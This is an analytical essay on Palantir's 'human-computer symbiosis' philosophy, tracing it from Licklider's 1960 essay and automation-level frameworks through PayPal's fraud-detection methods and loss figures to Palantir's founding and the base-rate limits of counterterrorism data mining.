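# Palantir's human-computer symbiosis: from PayPal fraud detection to military targeting

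## What human-computer symbiosis means and how to measure it

Palantir Technologies is an American software company whose products help armies, intelligence services, police forces and businesses combine and analyse their data. Its co-founders include Peter Thiel, who had earlier co-founded the payment company PayPal, and Alex Karp, its chief executive. Palantir's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator, gives 2003 as the founding year. *Programming Insight* (Udekwu, 2017), a dissertation on the company's software, gives 2004, when Thiel paid for a prototype by a PayPal engineer and two Stanford graduate students. Palantir wrote its first software for American intelligence agencies investigating terrorism. Gotham, its platform for intelligence and defence, still serves that market. Its users combine data from many sources and sensors and plan operations. Foundry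 is a general data platform on which a company or public agency can run its daily work. AIP (Artificial Intelligence Platform), introduced in 2023, connects large language models from outside suppliers to a customer's data. It also includes tools for building agents, which are language models set up to carry out a series of steps with other software.

Palantir has long described its software as an aid to human analysts. An early company line, quoted by Udekwu, was "We believe in augmenting human intelligence, not replacing it." Shyam Sankar, then the company's director of forward deployed engineering, called this idea "human-computer symbiosis" in MIT Technology Review's *Software That Augments Human Thinking* (2014). He traced the conviction behind it to PayPal's fight against fraud, and the term to a 1960 essay by the psychologist and computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider. Licklider used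 "symbiosis" in a fairly exact sense, and part of what he meant does not fit Palantir's promise to keep people in charge.

### Licklider's partnership

The term "symbiosis" comes from biology. Only one species of insect pollinates the fig tree, and the insect's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, so neither can survive without the other. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, hoped for a partnership between people and computers that would be about as close. Computers at the time worked on problems that were already fully specified. The programmer had to foresee every branch of the calculation, and the process stopped if an unforeseen case came up. Licklider wanted computers to help earlier, while a person was still working out what to ask, and to answer quickly enough to be useful as events unfolded.

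He admitted that his evidence that people needed such help was slight. It came from one technical worker, himself, whose working hours he tried to log in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating, plotting and converting. In one case he wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise, but no two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He spent several hours putting the results into comparable form, then a few seconds reading off the answer. He was also embarrassed to notice that he had been choosing what to work on largely by how much clerical work it would take.

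Licklider's log is an early attempt to measure what Palantir's engineers later called "friction", the effort lost between a person's question and the computer's answer. The log covers only Licklider, who was both subject and observer. The hours he counted as lost may also have been more useful than he made them sound, because reconciling six definitions of the same ratio teaches a person where the data are weak. Someone who receives only the finished graph may not know this. Licklider did not consider that loss of knowledge, which matters a good deal when the computer produces a list of suspects or targets instead of a graph.

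He used the log to work out a division of labour. People would set the goals and criteria, form the hypotheses, ask the questions and judge the results. They would also handle very unlikely situations, whose combined probability is "much too large to neglect", and fill in where the computer had no routine to apply. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, draw graphs and do the other routine work between decisions.

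Licklider's division of work between person and computer was less clear than summaries of his essay tend to suggest. He also expected the computer to make elementary evaluations of possible courses of action, wherever there was enough basis for a formal statistical analysis. It would do some diagnosis and pattern-matching too, with "a clearly secondary status" in those areas. He foresaw that the two contributions would sometimes be hard to separate, as when a computer suggests a course of action that agrees with what the person already felt to be right. His example of a machine that suggested courses of action was SAGE, the US military's computerised air-defence network.

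Licklider distinguished symbiosis from what he called "semi-automatic" systems. In older machinery, the person supplied the direction and the machine extended an arm or an eye. Some large computer-centred systems of the 1950s, he thought, had reversed this relation. Their designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short, so the remaining operators did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. They were "there more to help than to be helped". He did not say which systems he meant, but the term was probably an allusion to SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. For him, a person at the console was therefore not enough to make a system symbiotic. He would have wanted to know whether the machine was supporting the operator's thinking or the operator was doing what the machine could not.

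He used war to illustrate why speed mattered, describing a commander who tries to direct a battle with a computer on the usual schedule. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate, then prints twenty feet of numbers that only suggest a tactic to explore by simulation. The battle would have ended long before. He warned against counting on more than ten minutes for a critical military decision, so he expected commanders to need computers they could talk to. He thought a corporation president would take up such a partnership only as a hobby, because business usually leaves time for briefings and conferences. Businesses have been keener than he expected. For the third quarter of 2026, Palantir (2026) reported US commercial revenue of $984 million, which exceeded its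 US government revenue of $953 million for the first time.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions that people then considered their own, and he conceded the distant future of thinking "to machines alone". But he expected a fairly long interim in which symbiosis would be useful. A study group looking at the Air Force's research needs had estimated that machines would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance on their own before 1980. Licklider allowed about five years to develop symbiosis, which left fifteen to use it, though he wrote that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

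This weakens the case of anyone who cites Licklider in favour of keeping a person in charge. He assigned judgment to people because they were better at it in 1960, and expected even the setting of goals to fall to them "at least in the early years". That is a forecast about relative ability, and it no longer holds once the abilities change. Anyone who thinks a person should decide even where a machine would decide better needs another reason, and Palantir has at times offered one. In a 2013 company blog post, which Udekwu quotes, John Grant wrote of preserving "the essential role of human judgment and individual responsibility". Responsibility does not pass to an algorithm merely because the algorithm has improved, but this is a moral argument that Licklider did not make.

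### Augmentation, automation and the four functions

Augmentation means using software to make a person better at a task they still perform. Automation means handing a task, or a step of it, to a machine. Palantir's engineers have tended to present the two as rival philosophies. In MIT Technology Review, Ari Gesher contrasted the company's investigative tools with "automated decision making", in which an algorithm works everything out from past data.

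The distinction between automation and augmentation is reasonable for whole products, but it is less clear for the tasks within them. A program that plots Licklider's graphs automates the plotting and so augments the scientist who compares the experiments. Which word applies depends on how large a task one has in mind. Nearly all augmenting software automates something, so the promise to augment people and not replace them is hard to test until somebody lists the steps of the work and who does each.

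*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a basis for deciding which parts of a system to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each function, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

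The scale dates from 1978, when Sheridan and William Verplank described levels of automation that later writers standardised into ten. At the first level the person does everything unaided. At the fifth the machine carries out a decision once the person consents, at the seventh it acts first and reports afterwards, and at the tenth it needs nobody's approval. The level indicates who holds the authority but not much about what the machine is doing, which the four functions describe.

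A spam filter shows how they work. Each row below is a separate design choice.

| Function | By hand | In between | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | The user opens each message and looks up the sender | The program displays the sender's full address and earlier messages | The program scans every message and checks the sender against lists of known spammers |
| Analysing | The user works out whether the message is spam | The program highlights suspicious links and the user judges | The program calculates a spam score |
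| Choosing | The user decides what to do with the message | The program proposes the junk folder and the user accepts or refuses | A rule selects the junk folder for every message above a certain score |
| Acting | The user drags the message to the folder | The program moves the message after a click | The program moves the message without asking |

Most people's filters sit at the right-hand end of all four rows, though the user can rescue a message from the junk folder afterwards. Suppose somebody changes one setting so that the program asks before it moves anything. There is now a human in the loop, in the usual sense that the system cannot act until a person approves, but the first two rows have not changed. If 300 messages arrive in a day and the program asks about 40 of them, the user rules on those 40, perhaps from a subject line and a score. The program has still processed all 300,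 its design determined which facts about each message counted, and its scores determined which 40 the user would be asked about. If the mail server also rejected a hundred messages before delivery because the senders were on a blocklist, the user has no say over those.

So the phrase "a human is in the loop" means that a person decides whether a chosen action is carried out. That person may have read everything and formed their own view, or may know only what the machine has put on the screen. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) applies the four functions to military command, using the example of THAAD, the US Army's system for intercepting ballistic missiles. THAAD has relatively high automation in gathering and analysing information, and even in choosing an action. Only acting remains largely manual,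 so a person controls whether the system carries out a specific action. That person is in the loop, but the other three functions are mostly complete before they step in.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommended automating the early functions of gathering and analysing information. They thought designers could automate these to a very high level, particularly where the algorithms are highly reliable, but should keep automation of the choice of action at a moderate level when lives are at stake. By moderate they meant that the operator should take part in the steps leading up to the decision and then make it, rather than only supply the final click.

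They supported this with an experiment by Rovira and colleagues, a laboratory simulation in which participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and pick a friendly unit to engage it. One version of the software listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units. Three other versions made recommendations: a ranking of all the pairings, the best three, or only the best one. When the advice was correct, recommendations improved accuracy more than the plain list did and made decisions faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy dropped steeply with all three kinds of recommendation, but not with the plain list. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo's explanation was that people who get a list still have to weigh the options themselves, with the underlying data in view. The simulation doesn't show how large the effect would be in a wartime headquarters, but it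 does suggest that the boundary between analysing and choosing matters in practice, and that a designer can move it by changing what appears in one window.

Licklider's partnership fits the four functions reasonably well. The machine does most of the gathering. Analysis is shared, with the person supplying hypotheses and the machine testing them. The person chooses, with some statistical advice. Licklider wrote very little about the fourth function, acting. Sankar described Palantir similarly in 2014: "We focus on helping humans investigate hypotheses." By that description, the analyst has a leading part in analysis as well as in choosing. If a product instead scored people or objects and gave the analyst a ranked list, the machine would do much of the analysis, even though a human would still be in the loop and the company could still call the product augmentation.

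Has Palantir kept to its stance as its products took on scoring, language models, agents and targeting? A person may remain somewhere in the process throughout, so the answer depends on who gathers the information, who analyses it, who chooses and who acts in each product. What does the stance imply for human control of military AI if the person who approves a strike has little time and sees mainly what the software has prepared?

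## How PayPal combined fraud algorithms with human investigators

PayPal launched its payment service in October 1999. Customers could send money to anyone with an email address, paying from a credit card, a bank account or a PayPal balance. By the end of June 2000 the service had 2.2 million accounts and was spreading quickly among buyers and sellers on the auction site eBay. It also had a great deal of fraud, which Max Levchin, PayPal's chief technology officer, and Peter Thiel, who became its chief executive that September, later described as a threat to the company's survival. Palantir's executives trace their views on people and machines to the way PayPal dealt with the fraud.

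### How thieves took the money

A credit card payment reached the recipient's PayPal account within seconds, but it was not final. If a thief had used somebody else's card, the owner could dispute the charge once it appeared on a statement. The card network then took the money back from PayPal in a charge-back. By that time the thief had often withdrawn the cash, and PayPal was liable for the whole amount. Quinn and Roberds, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, explained that card issuers left such losses with merchants who never saw the card because the issuers could not manage the risk of guaranteeing those payments.

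Charge-backs also arrive late. In a January 2004 talk to students, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Coping with Fraud* (2004), Levchin and Thiel recalled founding PayPal without knowing what a charge-back was. None arrived for the first six months, and they concluded that people were fundamentally good.

Roelof Botha, who joined PayPal in the spring of 2000, described the main fraud scheme in Sequoia Capital's *PayPal*, a podcast episode he hosted many years later. A thief charged $200 or $300 to a stolen card and moved the money to a second account. There the thief combined it with money from other cards and withdrew the total. A computer program could open the accounts and charge the cards, so one person could repeat the scheme thousands of times. Such programs could also collect the $5 to $10 bonus PayPal paid new customers.

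Fixed rules are a poor defence against someone who can test them. If PayPal held every payment above $500, for example, a thief who saw a $600 payment held and a $400 payment go through would soon be sending $490. Similarly, when Levchin renamed the fields in the sign-up form to break fraudsters' scripts, one fraudster emailed him that the scripts still worked and had created 20,000 accounts that day. Levchin remembered getting about half a dozen such emails a week. These stories are later recollections, but PayPal told investors in 2002 that it expected technically knowledgeable criminals to keep trying to get around its defences.

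Stricter rules would have stopped more fraud but also blocked more honest customers. In February 2001, Salon (2001) reported a growing backlash over locked accounts and unjustified charge-backs, with some small traders trying to organise class-action lawsuits. PayPal's representatives acknowledged that they had made mistakes and that their methods were aggressive, but argued that the level of fraud warranted those methods. The loss rates PayPal later published do not include the cost of these false positives, innocent cases flagged as fraud.

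### The losses in PayPal's own accounts

The usual figure for PayPal's fraud losses is $10 million a month. Jimmy Soni, who wrote the PayPal history *The Founders*, said on the Sequoia podcast that losses reached that level "at one point". The Stanford talk put them at about $12 million a month in June 2000. According to *In Data We Trust*, a later profile of Levchin on the blog of the software vendor Mixpanel, the company was losing millions every week.

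PayPal's accounts do not support any of these figures. In the registration statement it filed with the US securities regulator before going public, PayPal (2002) reported a provision for transaction losses of $11.0 million for all of 2000. The provision is an estimate of what a period's payments will cost in fraud, disputes and unpaid debts, including charge-backs still to come. The loss rate in the table below is the provision divided by the total value of payments.

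| Quarter | Value of payments ($m) | Provision for losses ($m) | Loss rate | Share paid by credit card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2000 | 248.8 | 2.6 | 1.04% | 81.0% |
| July–September 2000 | 422.8 | 5.1 | 1.21% | 74.1% |
| October–December 2000 | 543.6 | 3.3 | 0.61% | 56.9% |
| January–March 2001 | 642.7 | 3.1 | 0.48% | 48.8% |
| April–June 2001 | 746.9 | 2.4 | 0.33% | 50.5% |
| July–September 2001 | 924.6 | 4.2 | 0.45% | 53.2% |
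| October–December 2001 | 1,205.8 | 5.1 | 0.42% | 52.3% |

Even in the worst quarter, the provision averaged only $1.7 million a month. Accounting definitions can't explain the gap. Gross charge-backs on stolen cards, before any recoveries, came to $8.9 million for 2000. Of that, $5.7 million came from one episode between July and October, or $1.4 million a month. PayPal separately booked $5.0 million in sign-up and referral bonuses as a marketing cost in the third quarter. Even if fraudsters had collected all of those bonuses, the combined loss would have been about $3.4 million a month.

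The figure in the Stanford talk is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the talk. A fraud loss of $12 million in June 2000 would have been over 14 per cent of an average month's payments in that quarter, yet Levchin and Thiel gave the highest rate they ever saw as "well above 1%". The founders may have been remembering the company's total losses, which, excluding non-cash items, were about $10.4 million a month in the second quarter of 2000 and $12.2 million a month in the third. That is a guess, and it conflicts with the talk, which counted fraud on top of salaries and bonuses.

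Even the smaller loss figures were dangerous for PayPal. It had only begun charging fees in June 2000, and in the third quarter it earned $1.0 million from them, about a fifth of what it set aside for losses. MasterCard fined it for excessive charge-backs, and PayPal would have lost most of its business if it had lost the right to take cards. Online shops were reporting higher rates than PayPal's. A Gartner survey that PayPal cited put their average charge-back rate at 2.64 per cent, and Quinn and Roberds mention trade reports of card fraud as high as 2.1 per cent on the web, about ten times the rate in face-to-face sales. But shops earned a margin on their goods, while PayPal in 2000 charged business accounts an average of 2.1 per cent of each payment and personal accounts nothing, so a loss of 1.2 per cent left little to cover its other costs.

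### From a suspicious payment to an investigator

PayPal named its monitoring system Igor after a fraudster who had boasted that the company would never stop him, according to *Zero to One* (2014), a book about start-ups that Thiel wrote with Blake Masters. There is little contemporary information about the system, but the registration statement describes two lines of defence. The first screened every card payment as money entered PayPal, using behavioural scores that the company had developed, outside software and a check of the cardholder's address. The second, Igor, monitored patterns in accounts and transactions to limit the damage once fraudulent money was inside. According to Commoncog's *PayPal*, a business case study, Soni's book has a whole chapter on how the system came about.

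A patent application that Levchin and a colleague, Robert Frezza, filed in February 2001 describes the method much more fully. *System and method for depicting on-line transactions* (Levchin and Frezza, 2007) never mentions Igor and, like most patents, covers many possible versions of the invention. It shows what PayPal's engineers had worked out by early 2001, which may differ from what the company's investigators saw on their screens.

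The process starts with a database of payments. For each payment, the system can store the amount, the time, the sender and recipient, and the network addresses and locations of their computers. It can also store the type of card or bank account, the age of each PayPal account and the number of earlier payments. Nobody has to collect this data by hand, because every payment generates it.

Levchin and Frezza wrote of more than 100,000 transactions a day. Spending one minute on each would take 208 people working eight hours every day. The program therefore applies criteria to pick out suspicious payments and accounts. It may look for a payment close to the maximum, a request to withdraw a large sum, or many payments through one account in a short time. It may also look for a new account that starts moving large sums soon after it opens, or a chain of accounts that each pass on exactly what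 they received.

A single payment rarely proves much, so the program next traces the money back to the card or bank account that supplied it and forward to the point where it leaves PayPal. The program can then search again from either end. If the money leaves through a certain bank account, for example, it can look for everything else that has flowed into that account. A search that begins with one payment may therefore find a much larger set of connected transactions.

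The program draws this set as a graph, with points (nodes) for accounts, credit cards and banks, joined by lines (edges) for payments. A thicker line can mean a larger sum, and its colour can show the period in which the payment took place. The shape of a node can indicate whether it is a card, a PayPal account or a withdrawal. A line might flash if somebody had made several payments from one network address.

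At this stage the investigator takes over. A stolen-card scheme typically looks like a funnel, with many cards feeding many accounts and all the money leaving through one exit. Thieves tend to hurry, so a funnel in a single colour, with payments close together in time, is more suspicious than one in a range of colours, which could be months of ordinary auction sales. The investigator can ask for another trace, add details such as network addresses, or remove clutter and look again. If the pattern still looks like fraud, the system can freeze the accounts or hold the payments, and the company can take the case to the police.

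Like Licklider, Levchin and Frezza gave this work to a person because a person was better at it. They reasoned that fraud is "amorphous" and takes flexibility to recognise, and that comparing every part of every graph with every known pattern might be too much for the computers of 2001. The second reason is weaker now that computers are faster. They also allowed for software to do part or all of the analysis, especially where a pattern exactly matched a known fraud.

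The least documented part of the process is how an investigator's finding led to a better rule. The patent includes stored lists of fraudulent characteristics and patterns, but it does not explain how a closed case would change either list. In the Mixpanel profile, Levchin called the losses "paying tuition". His team recorded what it lost, fed the data back into its models and stopped allowing whatever had cost too much. Such a feedback loop is plausible, and PayPal would have needed one because fraudsters kept changing their methods. But Levchin was describing it well over a decade later, and he spoke only of learning from losses. If an investigator stopped a fraud before PayPal lost money, the team could learn from the case only if someone recorded the investigator's decision.

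### A ring of 200 accounts

A hypothetical example shows what the graph could add. A thief opens 200 accounts over one weekend. The thief uses each of 190 accounts to charge $240 to a different stolen card, staying under the $250 that PayPal then let a customer send before verifying a bank account. Each of the 190 accounts sends its $240 to one of the other ten, so each of the ten collects $4,560 from 19 senders. The thief then asks to withdraw the total of $45,600 from the ten accounts to the same bank account.

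At ten minutes each, an investigator would need over 33 hours to review the accounts one at a time. Most would look harmless, because a new customer using one card to pay a seller $240 is common on an auction site. The ten collecting accounts would look a little odd, but a popular new seller's account might look the same.

Suppose one of the $4,560 withdrawals meets the criterion for a large withdrawal from a new account. The program traces it forwards to the bank account, back from there to the other nine collecting accounts, and back again to the 190 senders and their cards. The investigator opens one case and sees a funnel, with every line in the same colour. She adds the network addresses, finds that 170 of the 190 payments came from two computers, and stops the ring by holding ten withdrawals. This might take an hour. Seeing the accounts together saves time, but more importantly, it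 reveals evidence of fraud that exists only at the level of the group. Somebody who carefully reviewed the 200 accounts separately might never find it.

Honest customers can produce a graph nearly identical to the thief's. For example, 190 families might each pay $240 for a school trip to one of ten teachers, who all withdraw the money to the school's bank account. Many of the families might have opened accounts for this purpose, and most might pay on the last weekend before the deadline. To tell this case from fraud, the investigator has to ask whether the payments come from 190 different homes and whether the name on each card belongs to the person who paid. Grouping cases lets her stop many fraudulent accounts with one decision, but if she judges by the graph's shape alone, she would freeze these 200 honest accounts just as quickly.

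She can also judge only the cases that reach her. A more patient thief could spread the withdrawals over three weeks and several banks, keep each one below the threshold and never appear on her screen. Levchin and Frezza mentioned choosing some starting points at random. That would be sensible, because investigators could then find frauds that the criteria miss and learn what is wrong with the criteria.

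### The claim that machines caught 80 per cent

Shyam Sankar described PayPal's method to MIT Technology Review in 2014. He said the automated system "catches 80 percent of the fraud, the dumb fraud", but was not good enough to catch the most sophisticated criminals. PayPal therefore built tools that let people search for the other 20 per cent themselves.

The 80/20 split is safest taken as a rule of thumb. The 80 per cent figure has no contemporary source. Sankar was speaking as a Palantir executive more than a decade after the events, and he did not specify what he was counting, which makes a large difference. If software stops 80 attempts worth $50 each and misses 20 worth $2,000 each, it has caught 80 per cent of the attempts but 9 per cent of the money. The figure also requires an estimate of the total, including frauds that neither the software nor the investigators stopped. PayPal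 could have estimated this from charge-backs, but only months later and without cleanly separating thieves from dishonest sellers.

The founders' emphasis has varied. In the 2004 talk at Stanford, they described a "numerically-driven" system that could tell instantly, and with a very high degree of certainty, whether somebody was sending stolen money. They mentioned investigating suspicious payments but did not credit human analysts with finding what the software had missed, so a listener would have thought that PayPal beat fraud with mathematics. The omission may not mean much, since they also told the audience that the tools were secret and still in use.

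BCG's 2013 piece *A Conversation with PayPal Cofounder Max Levchin* gave people a larger role than earlier accounts had. Levchin said PayPal had taught him to divide any data problem into pattern recognition, which people are good at, and data processing, which computers are good at. He advised finding the best people for the first and the best programmers for the second.

In Thiel's account in *Zero to One*, PayPal first wrote software to find and cancel fraudulent payments automatically. Thieves worked out what it was doing within an hour or two and changed their tactics, and the new tactics fooled the software more easily than they fooled people. Levchin's team then rebuilt the system so that the computer flagged the most suspicious payments and a human operator made the final judgment. Thiel credits this hybrid with PayPal's first quarterly profit, in early 2002.

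Fraud control can explain only part of PayPal's profit. PayPal's *Form 10-Q* (2002) reports net income of $1.2 million for the first quarter of that year, against a loss of $29.3 million a year earlier. Revenue had grown by $34.7 million, and the charge for writing down goodwill and similar assets had fallen by $15.6 million, largely because of a new accounting standard. The provision for transaction losses had risen from $3.1 million to $6.9 million. Low loss rates presumably helped PayPal to grow without going bankrupt, so the hybrid approach deserves some of the credit, but its connection to the profit is less direct than a reader of *Zero to One* might reasonably imagine.

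All three accounts combine people and software, but they also differ in how much of the analysis people do, which matters for what Palantir took from PayPal. In Thiel's version, the computer flags what is suspicious and a person confirms or rejects it. In Sankar's, people do much more of the analysis, following their own ideas through the data without waiting for the software to find something. The patent falls between the two. In it, a program chooses the starting point and an investigator can extend the search. PayPal may well have worked in all three ways. The patent is contemporary evidence for the middle one, and the registration statement supports a human role more generally, since it lists the success of the "risk management team" separately from the company's tools and technology.

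### Other reasons why fraud fell

PayPal's loss rate fell from 1.08 per cent in the first nine months of 2000 to 0.42 per cent in the same months of 2001. The drop was probably steepest for stolen cards, where investigators using graphs could help most. Gross charge-backs for unauthorised card use were about 0.7 per cent of payments in 2000 and 0.14 per cent in the first nine months of 2001. Charge-backs from disputes with sellers fell from 0.4 to 0.25 per cent. Some charge-backs for 2001 had yet to arrive when PayPal compiled the figures, which makes both falls look larger than they were. The episode between July and October 2000 also raised that year's figure, producing 64 per cent of its charge-backs for unauthorised cards.

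The most famous of several other changes PayPal made over the same period was the Gausebeck-Levchin test, which made new customers type distorted letters shown in an image. It was among the first commercial uses of what people now call a CAPTCHA. David Gausebeck, a PayPal engineer, was looking for a task that was easy for people and hard for computers. Levchin bought every text-recognition program he could find in a local electronics shop to make sure that none could read the letters. Levchin said on the Sequoia podcast that account creation fell by 50 per cent once the test went live, and Gausebeck said that the easy high-volume attacks stopped at once.

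The quarterly figures show no such fall. PayPal added 1.4 million accounts in the second quarter of 2000, 1.5 million in the third, 1.8 million in the fourth, and at least 1.6 million in each quarter through September 2001. Rapid growth within a quarter could hide a sharp drop, or PayPal may have removed fake accounts from its totals. Either way, Levchin's figure is a recollection. Unlike Igor, the test helped without involving an investigator or looking for fraud. It made sign-ups hard to automate, so someone opening a ring of 200 accounts would have to spend an evening typing.

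Bank account verification is better documented. PayPal made two deposits of between 1 and 99 cents into the customer's bank account, and the customer typed the two amounts into the website as a four-digit code, so deposits of 12 and 35 cents gave 1235. Only someone who could see the bank statement would know the code. The registration statement describes the technique and reports 3.0 million verified bank accounts by September 2001.

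Verification also let customers pay from a bank account instead of a card, which PayPal wanted anyway because a bank transfer cost it 3 cents and a card payment cost it 1.9 per cent plus 18 cents. The share of payments made by card fell from 76.7 per cent in the first nine months of 2000 to 51.1 per cent in the same months of 2001, and PayPal named this as one of the reasons for its lower losses. If all losses came from card payments, which is nearly true, the loss on each dollar paid by card fell from 1.40 to 0.82 cents, a smaller proportional drop than in the overall loss rate. By this rough estimate, the shift away from cards, which reduced losses without any algorithm or investigator having to catch fraud, accounts for between a third and a little over half of the total improvement, depending on which of the two changes is applied first.

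Spending limits also mattered. In June 2001 PayPal raised the sending limit for unverified customers from $250 to $1,000 and warned investors that losses might rise. The loss rate rose from 0.33 to 0.45 per cent in the next quarter. A higher limit would be expected to increase losses, but it may not be the whole cause, because international payments were also growing and relied more on cards. PayPal also tightened the conditions for its sign-up and referral bonuses. The average cost per new account fell from $3.68 to 13 cents, which left little reason to open fake accounts for the bonus.

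PayPal did not say how much each of these measures contributed to the fall, and it can't be worked out from the published figures. In the Stanford talk, the speakers also said that fraudsters had helped the company by ruining its competitors, which they called a "perverse symbiotic relationship". Igor probably helped a good deal with organised stolen-card fraud, but the evidence does not show that it was the main reason for the fall, or that its human investigators contributed more than its software.

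### How much of the system was automatic

PayPal had automated all four functions for ordinary payments. Software gathered the data, scored the card, accepted or refused the payment and moved the money. It did so an average of 171,000 times a day in the first nine months of 2001. People had set the rules beforehand, but nobody decided whether to let each payment through.

Software and investigators divided the work more evenly when a cluster looked suspicious. The software still gathered the data automatically, and it traced connections that would have taken an investigator hours to trace by hand. It also selected the starting point and drew the graph, while the investigator interpreted it and could ask for more. If she decided to stop the money, the software applied the freeze. People were most involved in a small proportion of cases that software had selected, so describing PayPal as a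 system run by human judgment is much more accurate for those cases than for the company as a whole.

Those investigators had the advantage of time. Payments between PayPal accounts were instant, but a withdrawal to an American bank took three to five business days, and a cheque took one or two weeks. Levchin and Frezza suggested extending the delay by automatically holding all withdrawals, or all large ones, for perhaps a day while someone looked for fraud. A mistaken hold would annoy an honest customer but could be lifted the next morning. But in January 2001 PayPal introduced a debit card that let selected business customers withdraw their money from a cash machine immediately.

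## How Palantir turned the PayPal method into software for analysts

After selling PayPal to eBay, Thiel set up a hedge fund called Clarium, where Joe Lonsdale and Stephen Cohen worked before co-founding Palantir with him. In his Stanford talk *The Path to Palantir*, Cohen (2013) recalled that Thiel sat down with him around mid-2004 and proposed taking "some of the ideas from the PayPal anti-fraud platform" and generalising them to counterterrorism. They planned to sell to the US government first, and also hoped to change how large companies made sense of their own data.

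Cohen went from his last computer science exam at Stanford to a small office on Sand Hill Road and started work on a prototype. He had about eight weeks before a meeting with Gilman Louie, the president of In-Q-Tel, the venture capital fund of the US intelligence agencies. Cohen admitted that the prototype was "light on the backend elements", the parts of a program that store, combine and search the data out of the user's sight. Most of the effort had gone into what appeared on the screen. Louie joked that if the team couldn't help with counterterrorism, they had a bright future in video games. In-Q-Tel invested anyway, putting $2 million into the first funding round according to Udekwu, and Louie began introducing the team to people in government.

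For a while the team flew to Washington every other week. Cohen asked officials what they wanted, but he learned more from watching which parts of the prototype they used and where they looked. He went home, made changes and came back, and one government sponsor began introducing him as "Mr Two Weeks". By his account, the product's concept settled around the time of these meetings. The software would let people do the kinds of reasoning that machines could not. He called human-computer symbiosis a somewhat simplistic name for this.

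Lonsdale puts the idea earlier. In an essay written some 17 years after the founding, he recalled that "man-machine symbiosis" was already at the forefront of discussions when he began recruiting in 2003. The timing matters a little because it affects whether the philosophy guided the design or described one that customers in Washington had already helped to choose. The earliest dated statement of the idea that Udekwu quotes is a company blog post by Ari Gesher from March 2007, which is too late to settle the question. Cohen's account is more detailed and less flattering, which counts slightly in its favour.

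### What Palantir took from PayPal

The clearest connection between PayPal and Palantir is the people involved. Thiel proposed the idea and provided the money, and a PayPal engineer worked on the prototype. Palantir also adopted PayPal's approach of giving investigators tools to follow their own ideas through the data.

Gotham's display also resembles the graph in Levchin and Frezza's patent application. Both consist of points and lines, but Gotham allows many more kinds of object, including people, phones, addresses and documents, and its lines can stand for calls, family ties or membership of an organisation as well as payments. The resemblance isn't strong evidence that one display came from the other, because social scientists such as J.L. Moreno had been drawing relationships as points and lines for decades.

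Palantir probably did not reuse any of PayPal's code. Cohen speaks only of ideas, and Lonsdale doesn't mention PayPal's software. The code would have belonged to PayPal, which was by then part of eBay. If the team had brought Igor's code with them, they would have had less reason to show In-Q-Tel a prototype with so little behind its interface.

Palantir eventually built its back end for a different job. PayPal's payments all passed through its own system in one format, whereas Palantir, by Lonsdale's account, had to connect hundreds of types of old government databases, each with its own language and security rules, and keep new kinds of audit trail of what users did.

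Palantir left out the larger part of PayPal's system, the automatic screen that handled ordinary payments and let investigators concentrate on a few clusters. There were good reasons not to try building a similar screen for terrorists.

### Why the automatic screen does not transfer to terrorism

PayPal learned from charge-backs, which came late but in large numbers, and each one identified a payment that had gone wrong. Intelligence analysts have few confirmed cases to learn from. If the police break up a plot early, analysts may never learn whether the people involved would have carried it out. Analysts who wrongly suspect someone also receive no later report, like a charge-back, that corrects the mistake.

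Jonas and Harper (2006) made this argument in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Jeff Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM and Jim Harper worked on information policy at Cato. They pointed out that software for detecting card fraud learns from many thousands of known frauds a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happened once or twice every few years and each involved different planning. Without examples, a program can only look for unusual behaviour. But everybody is unusual in some respect, and a terrorist can defeat the search by acting as normally as possible.

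Even a very good classifier would be limited by the base rate, the share of cases in a population that are guilty. Imagine a program that catches 99 per cent of guilty cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent ones. The table applies it to a million payments, of which 1 per cent are fraudulent, and to 300 million people, of whom 3,000 are plotting an attack. The last row applies it to a much smaller group of people with links to known suspects.

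| What the program searches | Cases | Guilty | Guilty and flagged | Innocent and flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 1 in 2 |
| The whole population | 300,000,000 | 3,000 | 2,970 | 2,999,970 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| People linked to known suspects | 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 1 in 2 |

The program is equally accurate in all three rows. When it screens payments, half of its flags are right, so an investigator who reviews them will find plenty of fraud. When it screens the whole population, almost all of its flags are wrong. If checking each flagged person took one working day, 12,000 investigators would need about a year, and nearly four in five of them would not find a single plotter.

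Jonas and Harper made the same calculation for a medical test. If the test is right 99 per cent of the time and the disease affects one person in a thousand, testing every American would find 297,000 sick people and lead to biopsies for nearly three million healthy ones. They also cited the law professor Jeffrey Rosen, who calculated that searching the population for the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 with 99 per cent accuracy would identify some three million people as potential terrorists.

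Jonas and Harper's one real example is less convincing than their arithmetic. Shortly after the attacks, Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, wrote a program to search for people who might have ties to terrorists, using criteria that included ethnicity and religion. It produced a list of 1,200 people, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper called this a false positive rate of more than 99 per cent, meaning the share of people on the list who were innocent. The 1 per cent in the calculation above measures something different, the share of innocent people who get flagged. By that measure Asher's error rate was tiny, since he flagged about 1,200 people out of nearly 300 million. A random list of that length would almost certainly have contained no hijackers, and the FBI could have checked 1,200 people.

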